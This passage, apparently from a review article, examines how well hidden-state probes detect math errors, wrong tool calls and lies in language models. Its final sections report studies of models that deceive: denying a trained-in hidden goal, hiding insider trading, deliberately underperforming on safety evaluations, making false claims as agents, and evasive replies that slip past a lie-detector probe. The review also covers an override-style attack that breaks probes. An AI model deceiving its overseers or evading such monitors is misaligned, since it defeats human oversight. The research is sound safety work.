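Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for a given model, and difficulty for the model matters more here. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the prompt alone to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A probe can therefore approach the scores in the table before the model has written a solution that could contain a mistake.

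This signal can also weaken as a model gets better at the task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has an adjustable setting for how much it reasons before answering. Raising this setting from low to high increased the model's success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so at least part of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could not use.

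Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the usual test cannot separate difficulty from mistakes. Let λ be the share of wrong-right pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{same problem}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{different problems}}.$$

With one solution per problem, λ is zero and the first term disappears. A probe that detects only difficulty can then get any score up to the limit set by how predictable the model's failures are. All the scores in the table were computed with one solution per problem.

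To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. This crude predictor used neither the solution nor the wording of the question, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut then re-examined *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that read a model's first four tokens of reasoning. Bulut's close reconstruction on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 0.849 across problems. But when the same probe had to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, about chance, on 22 problems with enough of both. Probes trained for that comparison did slightly better from about the 32nd token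 on, at 0.52 to 0.56. These results concern the start of a solution, and a probe has more to read in a finished one.

### Controls for difficulty, wording and stated confidence

Yuan and colleagues compared the average probe scores of right and wrong finished solutions, using only problems on which a model had produced both. For the 3B model, right solutions averaged 0.278 and wrong ones 0.481. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.55 for that model, 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B.

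This is the best evidence in the study that the probe detects something about the solution itself, but the effect is much weaker than the headline scores would lead a reader to expect. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a *d* between 0.55 and 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69, while the 3B probe reached 0.95 across different problems. For the 14B model, *d* was only 0.13, or an AUROC of about 0.54, although the paper's text gives the range as 0.55 to 0.83. For the DeepSeek model, the difference was reversed (−0.30), but with 14 problems it was not statistically significant. The comparison does not include the 32B and 72B models, so we don't know how much of their high scores would remain under it.

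Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to repair wrong answers by altering hidden states, choosing among several solutions, and asking the model to try again. None of these methods helped reliably. When the 3B model wrote 12 solutions per problem, picking the one with the lowest probe score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 56% for a random pick. Knowing a problem's difficulty doesn't help to choose among solutions to it, so this result also suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the 0.95.

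A second control tests whether the wording alone reveals the mistake. For the 3B model, a classifier that used only the words of a solution's first step reached an AUROC of 0.59, while the probe on the hidden state after the same step reached 0.79. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors internally without showing them in the text. But the hidden state also draws on the problem statement, which the text classifier did not see, so some or all of the gap could come from information about the problem's difficulty.

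The scores in this control are also uncertain. The probe's first-step score comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. On those 89, the probe scored only 0.80 when given the whole solution, far below its 0.95 on 200 problems, and the paper does not explain the difference. First-step scores would be close to full-solution scores if both depended mostly on the problem.

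A stronger text classifier can almost match a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Their text classifier used eleven features of the whole solution, such as how often the model checked or abandoned its work. It scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe was a small neural network that read two layers at every step, which gave it more information than a single-layer probe would have. It scored 0.81 on both models, so doubling the model's size made no visible difference. The probe's advantage over the text classifier was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum difference the researchers had decided in advance to count.

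Even with an AUROC of 0.81, many wrong solutions also went undetected at an ordinary cutoff of 0.5. The probe for the 8B model missed 81% of the wrong solutions in which one step had put the right answer out of reach, and 47% of those that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. On problems that the model could almost never solve, it missed about the same share as in the first group. If the probe detected only problem difficulty, it should have flagged these solutions most easily, so it probably detects something else as well. However, some of these problems may have wrong reference answers, which would make correct solutions count as wrong.

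As a final control, Yuan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Stated confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.674 on the 3B model. Measuring how often five separate solutions agreed did better, at 0.823, but requires generating all five. The probe is clearly more useful than asking the model, but this doesn't show that the model "knows" about a particular mistake. A high probe score may only mean that the problem is of a kind the model often gets wrong.

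### Wrong sums and planted mistakes

Simpler tasks make it easier to control what a probe can read. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Some of their detectors use two probes. One predicts the first digit the model is about to write, the other predicts the first digit of the correct sum, and the detector reports an error if the two differ. Other detectors are trained directly to predict whether the model's first digit will be right.

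Most of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time on a test set where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. These figures are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with an AUROC. Errors would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, because Gemma got only about 1% of these sums wrong. At that rate, a detector that was 95% accurate on both correct and incorrect sums would raise about five false alarms for every real error.

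Difficulty may partly explain the results here too. Some sums are more error-prone, such as those where a carry changes the first digit, and a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers could learn to recognise those sums. The two-part detectors are less open to this objection because they have to predict two specific digits.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) controlled for difficulty by writing two equally hard versions of arithmetic problems with two to four steps. One version contained a wrong result in an earlier step, such as a number that was off by one or ten times too large, and the other did not. They tested whether linear probes on single layers could tell the two versions apart. The four models they tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one was tested both with and without extended reasoning.

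Detection was nearly perfect, with a best AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. The same probes performed roughly at chance when predicting whether a planted mistake would lead to a wrong final answer, with scores between 0.47 and 0.53. The hidden states may still contain this information, because the researchers trained the probes only to detect planted mistakes, not to predict outcomes. Without extended reasoning, the models also solved only 23 to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, so there were few right answers that a planted mistake could change.

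Planted mistakes, like the false statements in *Truth*, are not the model's own. The task was also easy for both models to represent, with scores of 0.985 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.997 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are too close to 1 to show an effect of size.

Probes transferred well between types of planted mistake. When Goel and colleagues trained probes on four types and tested them on the fifth, the AUROC was above 0.91 for every model and type. The hardest case was a result off by one, which looks almost the same as a correct one. Sun and colleagues tested transfer across a larger change, from bare sums to the steps of word problems. Accuracy was about 85% when the model wrote each step as an equation, but the best detector reached only 72% when the model reasoned in its own words.

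The mathematics probes transferred less well to a different subject. Yuan and colleagues applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got an AUROC of 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. Probes trained on the science questions reached 0.54 and 0.69 on new questions. The 7B model's hidden states therefore did contain a usable signal on the new subject, but in a different direction from the one the mathematics probe had learned. For the 3B model, which had the best mathematics score on new problems, neither probe did much better than guessing.

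## Wrong tool calls in models of about 8 and 70 billion parameters

Language models increasingly use other software to do things such as look up a weather record or book a flight. The model writes a short command, known as a tool call, and another program carries it out. A wrong call is the model's own mistake, like a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, but it can do more harm because some actions can't be undone.

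Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the same tool-calling questions and fitted linear probes to detect the wrong calls. The probes' AUROC averaged about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with about 8 billion. Some of that gap probably comes from the questions and the kinds of mistake rather than from model size.

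### What can go wrong in a tool call

The model receives the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it needs. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool for this, `calc_binomial_probability`, needs two whole numbers (*n* trials and *k* successes) and a decimal *p* for the chance of success. The right call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

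Yeats and colleagues took 750 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. Of these, 600 use Python tools, 100 use Java tools and 50 use JavaScript tools. The paper *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* introduced the benchmark's checker, which breaks each call into its grammatical parts and tests them automatically, so no person has to label the calls.

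Yeats and colleagues sorted the wrong calls into six kinds. The examples in the table are made up to fit the die question, and the counts are averages calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Kind of mistake | Example | Calls per 750, nine models of about 8B | Calls per 750, four 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | `k=6` | 46 | 39 |
| Wrong type | `n="twenty"` | 34 | 23 |
| Syntax error | the closing bracket is missing | 10 | 16 |
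| Missing parameter | no value for `p` | 8 | 2 |
| Unnecessary call | the question needs no tool | 8 | 3 |
| Invented tool or parameter | `sides=6` | 4 | 2 |

Ordinary software can catch several of these by comparing the call with the tool's definition. It can't catch `k=6`, because the tool accepts any whole number for `k`. Wrong values are also the most common mistake at both model sizes, so a working probe would be most useful for detecting them.

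### Scores at the two sizes

Yeats and colleagues fitted a last-token probe to the finished calls at every fifth layer, training on 70% of each model's calls and testing on the rest. They excluded four models that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong, which left nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one with 14 billion and four with 70 billion.

Most models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best scores in the middle to late layers. An increase from 0.82 to 0.88 would cut the probe's error, measured as 1 − AUROC, by a third.

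The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong calls that the probe flags. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of calls that are wrong, so Yeats and colleagues divided each AUPR by that share. The result was above 3.5 for most models and about 2 points higher for the 70B models than for the smaller ones.

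More than half of this second gain of 2 points could come from larger models making fewer mistakes. A perfect probe has an AUPR of 1, so the highest possible score after the division is 1 divided by the share of wrong calls. That maximum rises from an average of 6.9 for the smaller models to 9.2 for the larger ones. A probe that scored 4 on the smaller models would score 5.3 on the larger ones if it reached the same fraction of the maximum.

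These probes would raise many false alarms even on the large models. With the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, later-layer probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls by 70B models, compared with 50 to 60% for the smaller models.

The scores for individual models are imprecise. Each test set had 225 calls, and a typical 70B model got only about 25 of them wrong, so an AUROC near 0.88 has a margin of about ±0.09. The group averages are more precise, but the 70B group has only four models. The 0.06 figure compares these two averages. A cleaner comparison would use only CoALM and xLAM, the two model lines that appear at both sizes.

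Post-training affected probe scores almost as much as model size did. Among models of about 8 billion parameters, probes scored about 0.05 higher on general instruction-tuned models than on models tuned for tool use. This difference doesn't explain the size gap, since tool-tuned models make up at least half of the 70B group too.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was left out of the main comparison, is an exception to the size trend. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 and flagged only 15 to 35% of right calls when catching 90% of wrong ones, which is at least as good as the 70B average. But the model got 47% of its calls wrong, which gave its probes several times as many mistakes to learn from, and about four fifths of those mistakes were of one kind, wrong types. Hermes-3, a tool-tuned model built on the same base model, made far fewer mistakes, and its probes reached an AUROC of only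 0.72 to 0.83.

### Whether fewer mistakes explain the gain

Larger models tend to be better at calling tools, so an apparent effect of size on probing could instead come from accuracy. Yeats and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's accuracy with its probe's AUROC, averaged over layers. Among the nine smaller models, accuracy accounted for just 0.5% of the variation in AUROC.

That is a weak test, because all nine models got between 84 and 89% of the calls right. With so few models, a sample correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

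Better evidence comes from CoALM-70B and the 14-billion-parameter phi-4. Both got about 85% of the calls right, the same as the average smaller model, but their probes scored about 0.08 higher, so accuracy alone can't explain the difference. The kind of mistake still might explain it, because both models made unusually many syntax errors. The checker couldn't parse the call in 36 of CoALM-70B's 114 mistakes and 53 of phi-4's 108, compared with 10 of 110 for the average smaller model. Such a call probably ends in an unusual way, which a probe could easily detect from the last token.

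A probe could also do fairly well by detecting only the programming language, just as a probe can score well on mathematics by detecting hard problems. The smaller models got about 92% of the Python questions right but under 60% of the Java and JavaScript questions. For watt-tool-70B, the most accurate model, 48 of the 66 wrong calls were for Java or JavaScript, compared with 102 of the 684 right ones. Flagging every call in those two languages would give an AUROC of 0.79 for this model.

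The same calculation gives an average of 0.72 for the nine smaller models and 0.74 for the four 70B models. So language could account for much of the score at either size, but for only about 0.02 of the 0.06 gap between the two sizes. It also can't explain CoALM-70B's high score, since language alone would give that model 0.68. Testing the probes within each language would show how much of the signal is about the call itself.

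### Training on some kinds of mistake and testing on others

A monitor will have to detect mistakes that nobody thought to include in its training data. To test whether a probe can do this, Yeats and colleagues divided the six kinds of mistakes into two groups. One contained wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and the other contained unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types. They trained a probe on one group and tested it on the other, with half of the correct calls in each set.

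Many models had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions. The 70B models scored about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the smaller ones, and their AUPR, again divided by the share of wrong calls, was 10 to 40% higher. Dividing the six kinds differently gave similar results, with the larger models as good or better. Yeats and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect something general about wrong calls, and that larger models represent it more generally.

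The result mostly shows transfer between two kinds of mistake, wrong values and wrong types, which is fewer than the design suggests. For watt-tool-70B, 31 of the 41 mistakes in the first group were wrong values, and 21 of the 25 in the second were wrong types. This model invented a tool or parameter only twice in 750 calls, far too few to show whether a probe would catch such a mistake. The language shortcut could also contribute to the transfer, because a probe that had learned to flag Java would keep working on a new kind of mistake if that kind was also common in Java.

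### Probes that read the model before the call

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of three developers. Its probes read the last token of the input, before the model writes the call, and were trained on something other than mistakes.

They first removed the tool list and asked each model the same question ten times to see which tool it tended to name. They then made two versions of the question, one in which the right tool had the name the model preferred and one in which an equivalent tool had an unfamiliar name, such as `geo_obs_historical` for weather records. They trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two versions apart, so its score measures a conflict between the tool name the model prefers and the tools available. They trained a similar probe for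 unfamiliar parameter names.

Finally, they tested whether the conflict score predicted mistakes when every question had such a conflict. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller model, then the larger one.

| Models | Wrong or invented tool | Invented parameter name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.73, 0.71 |

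For the choice of tool, the larger model's probe did better by 0.04 in all three pairs. With only 240 questions held out for testing, any one of these gains could be due to chance, but the agreement between the pairs makes a real effect more likely. For parameter names, the differences were smaller, and in one pair the larger model's probe did worse. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 13 of its 47 billion parameters for each token, so it is unclear which number to treat as its size.

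Qi and colleagues tested, on the 8B and 9B models only, whether the probe merely detects unfamiliar wording. They gave the tool a new name that still fitted the model's habits, such as `retrieve_weather_data`. Probes told this version from the original 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 86 to 87% for a real conflict. Unfamiliar wording therefore contributes to the signal but doesn't account for most of it.

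Both studies found a modest advantage for larger models and got their best scores from middle to late layers, but they covered largely different mistakes. Qi and colleagues did not train a probe for wrong values. The habits they measured were only weakly related to wrong values, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the choice of tool. In the BFCL data of Yeats and colleagues, wrong values were the most common mistake and invented names were very rare. Only the BFCL study therefore covers the mistakes that are hardest to catch by other means.

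### Smaller studies and simpler signals

Other comparisons of model sizes are less conclusive. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network on the last layer of three models. It classified 86% of calls correctly for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. The three models come from different families, so size is only one possible reason for the difference. Running each model three times and comparing its calls was right about 94 to 95% of the time but required much more computation.

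Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, predicted wrong tool calls without training an error probe. They averaged a model's hidden states over a few example requests for each tool, then measured how close a new request was to each average. A request about equally close to two tools was more likely to end in a wrong call. On BFCL, this signal had an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.78 for Gemma 3 12B, but the models made only 20 and 13 mistakes, too few to show whether model size affects the signal. A score calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each tool's full name did about as well, at 0.83 and 0.88.

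A probe is worth having only if it adds to what such output scores already show. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compares the two on AgentDojo, a benchmark of longer tasks such as banking and travel booking. In ordinary use, a last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.62 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.70 on Qwen2.5-14B. Entropy, a measure of how unsure the model was about each token of the call, had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.74. The gap was smaller on the larger model, partly because entropy did worse there.

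These probes had a harder task than those of Yeats and colleagues. They read the last layer before the model wrote the call, and Bhandari and Lingthep trained them on only about 340 examples per model, usually with a separate probe for each step of a task. The gain with size also disappeared under one kind of attack, called a system override by the researchers, where the probe on the 14B model fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, while the one on the 7B model scored 0.58.

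## Lies and deceptive answers in models from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Researchers assume that when a model lies, its hidden states represent the truth even though its answer is false. If they are right, lies should be easier to detect than mistakes made out of ignorance.

Single-layer probes often detect lies like those in their training data almost perfectly, even in models with about 1 billion parameters. Where detection is less accurate, it usually improves with model size. But the same probes often fail on lies of a different kind or style, and using a larger model doesn't by itself prevent this.

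### Establishing that an answer is a lie

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for that belief: the conversation contains the fact, for example in a tool result; the model gives the true answer when nothing pushes it to do otherwise; or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the model mistakenly believes it is false.

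The paper also tests whether such beliefs show up in hidden states. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in identical words. Researchers had trained only one of them to pursue that goal, so only its denial was a lie. A probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe reads several layers, so the result doesn't show that a single layer would be enough.

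A model trained to lie may not hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises this concern about many of the models used in such tests. One of the eight trained models in *Telling FIBS* may be an example. The probe's AUROC on that model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The model may not have represented the goal as its own until then.

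### The Apollo Research probe on Llama-3.3-70B

In early work on a large model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fitted a linear probe to layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They used two training sets, one with pairs of instructions and the other with answers to simple role-playing scenarios.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pairs work. The researchers write the model's reply themselves and use the same factual sentence in both examples. They tell the model to pretend to be an honest person before one copy and a deceptive person before the other. They also leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe gets the hidden states for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word "largest" or "smallest" that completes the sentence. Only the instruction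 differs between the two examples, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the hidden states.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on situations in which the 70B model deceived someone, such as by hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, but they still judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later research found that similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

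The Apollo study tested only one model, so it can't show an effect of size. Natarajan and colleagues used the same instruction pair on the smaller Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 for a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for a set of questions on which the model contradicted facts it knew. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The 9B model therefore contained the information the probes needed, but the instruction pair often produced a probe with the wrong direction.

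Size may not explain the difference between 0.518 on the 9B model and more than 0.96 on the 70B model, because the models also come from different families and each wrote its own deceptive answers.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers, and found that the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' scores. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the dataset where the original pair scored 0.374. However, they found that pair by trying all their candidates on the test data, so the gain on new data would probably be smaller.

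### Near-perfect scores and changes of style in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests the effect of size more directly, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar then tested whether a last-token probe could tell the two sets of answers apart.

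At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. It was already 0.999 for the 1B model, so the test leaves almost no room for larger models to do better.

These scores also don't show that the probe detects lies. Models told to lie still gave the right answer in 29 to 41% of cases. Kumar kept these answers in the data and, for the 4B and 27B models, compared them with real lies. The probe separated both groups from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. So it probably detects the instruction to lie, or the state that the instruction puts the model in, whether or not the model lies. A model that lies without being told to may not be in that state.

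Kumar next added a style to both instructions, such as answering like a pirate, Shakespeare or a five-year-old. Probes trained only on plain answers did much worse on these styled answers. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B. Kumar argues that the probes had learned surface features of plain answers, and that larger models replace more of those features because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

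The collapse depends heavily on the layer, so it may not show that probes become more fragile as models grow. The score of 0.49 comes from layer 27 of the 27B model. In a later experiment Kumar used layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.92 over the same eight styles. The 4B model was about equally robust in that experiment, with an average of 0.91, though the paper doesn't explain why this was well above its earlier 0.76. Probes at both layers of the 27B model score nearly 1 on plain answers, so a developer with only plain data could not have known which layer to choose.

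Training on more varied answers helped further. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.92 to 0.98 for both the 4B and 27B models. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, with an AUROC of about 0.93.

Kumar concludes that narrow training data, not size itself, caused the decline with size. The results support ruling out size better than they support blaming narrow data, because the change of layer accounts for most of the 27B model's recovery. Every style in the test also includes the instruction to lie, so a probe that detects only this instruction would still pass.

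### How many directions within a layer carry the signal

Lies may differ from honest answers along one direction or many. If different kinds of lie involve different directions, a probe trained on one kind may transfer poorly to another.

Kumar tested this with the principal components of the hidden states. The first component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Kumar reduced each hidden state to its positions along the first *k* components and fitted the probe to those *k* numbers. The table gives the resulting AUROC.

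| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first component's scores of 0.61 to 0.80 don't rule out a single direction carrying the signal, though Kumar treats them as decisive. The first component is the direction in which hidden states vary most for any reason, such as the topic or length of an answer, so it may not be the direction that best separates lies. The ordinary probe also uses only one direction, and it scores at least 0.998. The test does show that this best direction combines several components. Five are enough for an AUROC above 0.90 at every model size, and the number needed doesn't grow steadily with the model.

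Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used a different test, which removes one direction after another. They fitted a probe, took its direction *w*, and subtracted from every hidden state the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this step $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every example, so the old probe gives them all the same score. They then fitted a new probe to what was left and repeated the procedure until the new probe was no better than guessing. One round would have been enough if only one direction carried the signal, but it took about 20 rounds for Qwen2.5-3B and nearly 100 for Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

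The results of the two tests are compatible, because one well-chosen direction can separate the examples almost perfectly while many others also separate them to some extent. All of these directions lie within one layer, where a single-layer probe can combine them, so having many of them is not in itself a reason to read more layers. But it could help explain poor transfer, because with so many directions available, a probe may rely on some that work only on the training examples.

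In the same study, probes did better on larger models. The examples were arguments that each model wrote for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was about chance for the 1.5B models, 70 to 80% for the ordinary 7B and 14B Qwen models, and above 90% for the 7B DeepSeek model. Part of the rise may come from better examples, because small models were worse at following the instruction to deceive. A judge classified 66.5% of the 1.5B Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model.

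### Transfer between kinds of lie

An informal replication of the Apollo work ran the 70B model's published responses through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted new probes at the same relative depth. On held-out role-play examples, the AUROC rose with size within the Llama family, from 0.86 at 1B to 0.91 at 3B and 0.94 at 8B. But when the probes were tested on a dataset other than the one used for training, the average AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

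In some of these failures, the probes usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance did so in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27. The role-play data consist of free dialogue and the underperformance data of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format. The small models were also given lies that another model had generated.

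Kumar's study only partly avoids the change of format, but it covers a wider range of sizes. Besides the factual questions, it used role-play and a set of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. Probes scored at least 0.98 at every size when tested on the kind of data they were trained on. When they were trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC across the six combinations was 0.53 for the 1B model, 0.55 for 4B, 0.58 for 12B and 0.42 for 27B.

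These averages show no gain with size. Kumar interprets them as a sign that kinds of deception become more distinct in larger models, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak because the average rises slightly before it falls. The 27B model's low average reflects strong reversals, including a score of 0.15, as well as an absence of signal. Kumar further analyzes the two largest models and concludes that the choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. This conclusion needs checking because the starting averages in that analysis, 0.71 and 0.60, don't match the individual transfer scores in the same paper.

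Results are similar in another model family. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. A logistic regression at about two thirds of the model's depth had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies the model told about itself in a persuasion game, such as claiming to be human, but only 0.13 on lies about whether it knew how to do something hazardous. A probe that could also use products of pairs of numbers in the hidden state did no better on average.

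New probes trained within each of the four datasets scored between 0.75 and 1.00. The comparison isn't exact, because these probes read the answer to a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive. Wrong labels may also have affected some results, since *Did you lie?* reports label noise in a test that pressures models with harmful requests. But random label noise pulls an AUROC towards 0.5 and can't produce a score of 0.13. A probe that scores so low has learned something that correlates with honesty in the new data.

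Even a probe with a high AUROC on new data may miss many false claims when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a single-layer probe for false claims by AI agents that use tools. The probe read layer 27 of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of the agents' work. On real records from Google's Gemini, the AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral steps, the probe detected 57% of the records that contained false claims. At 1%, it detected only 19%, far below the 95 to 99% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat.

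### Training models with a lie detector up to 405 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, includes the largest models in this line of research. The researchers used a single-layer probe to help train models to be honest. They tested five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

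In preference learning, people or other models compare two responses, and the language model learns to write the kind they prefer. If the judges are easily fooled, they may reward convincing lies. The method under test therefore uses a probe to decide which responses need a more careful judge:

1. Fit a last-token probe to the middle layer, using responses labeled honest or deceptive.
2. Apply it to new pairs of one honest and one deceptive response, and flag those with a high score.
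3. Send flagged responses to a reliable but expensive judge, and the rest to a cheap judge who tends to prefer lies.
4. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated both judges with fixed rewards. An honest response gets a reward of 1, a lie that the probe misses gets 2, and a lie that it flags gets −1. The chance that the honest response wins is

$$P(\text{honest wins}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{honest}}}}{e^{R_{\text{honest}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}},$$

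where *R* is the reward. This gives 27% when the probe misses the lie and 88% when it flags it. With a threshold at which the probe flags 99% of lies, the honest response wins in about seven of every eight pairs.

After training at this threshold, the share of all responses that were deceptive and not flagged by the probe fell from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. The fall is statistically robust when the probe flags at least 80% of lies in the training data, even without the 405B model, which the researchers trained only once at each setting. In the Qwen family, the share also fell with size when the probe flagged at least 90% of lies.

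These figures measure how models behave after training with a detector, not how accurate the detector is. A model that never lied would have a rate of zero even with a useless probe. The rate is a share of all responses, including honest ones, so a rate of 14% does not mean that the probe misses 14% of lies. The trained models also write new lies, which can differ from those used to fit the probe.

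One test conversation shows how a probe can miss a lie. The model played an activist's assistant and knew that a company had obtained her personal data. When she asked how her protest was going, two separately trained versions of the 70B model did not mention the leak. One gave only good news, and its reply received a probe score of 1.0000. The other warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters, and its reply received 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 for an honest reply that disclosed the leak. Mentioning other problems may have made the evasive reply resemble an honest one.

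Better detection only partly explains why larger models ended up with less undetected deception. Before the final stage of training, each model learned to imitate the preferred responses, and larger models already deceived less at that point. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the overall trend occurs mainly because larger models learn more from the same examples. Most of the preferred responses were honest, so better learning would reduce lying even if the probe were equally accurate at every size.

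On the data the probe was built for, its AUROC was above 0.98 for every model in the study and tended to rise with size, especially in the Llama family. This supports the view that larger models separate familiar lies better, but the gain was small because the smallest models were already near the maximum.

### Whether size helps with unfamiliar lies

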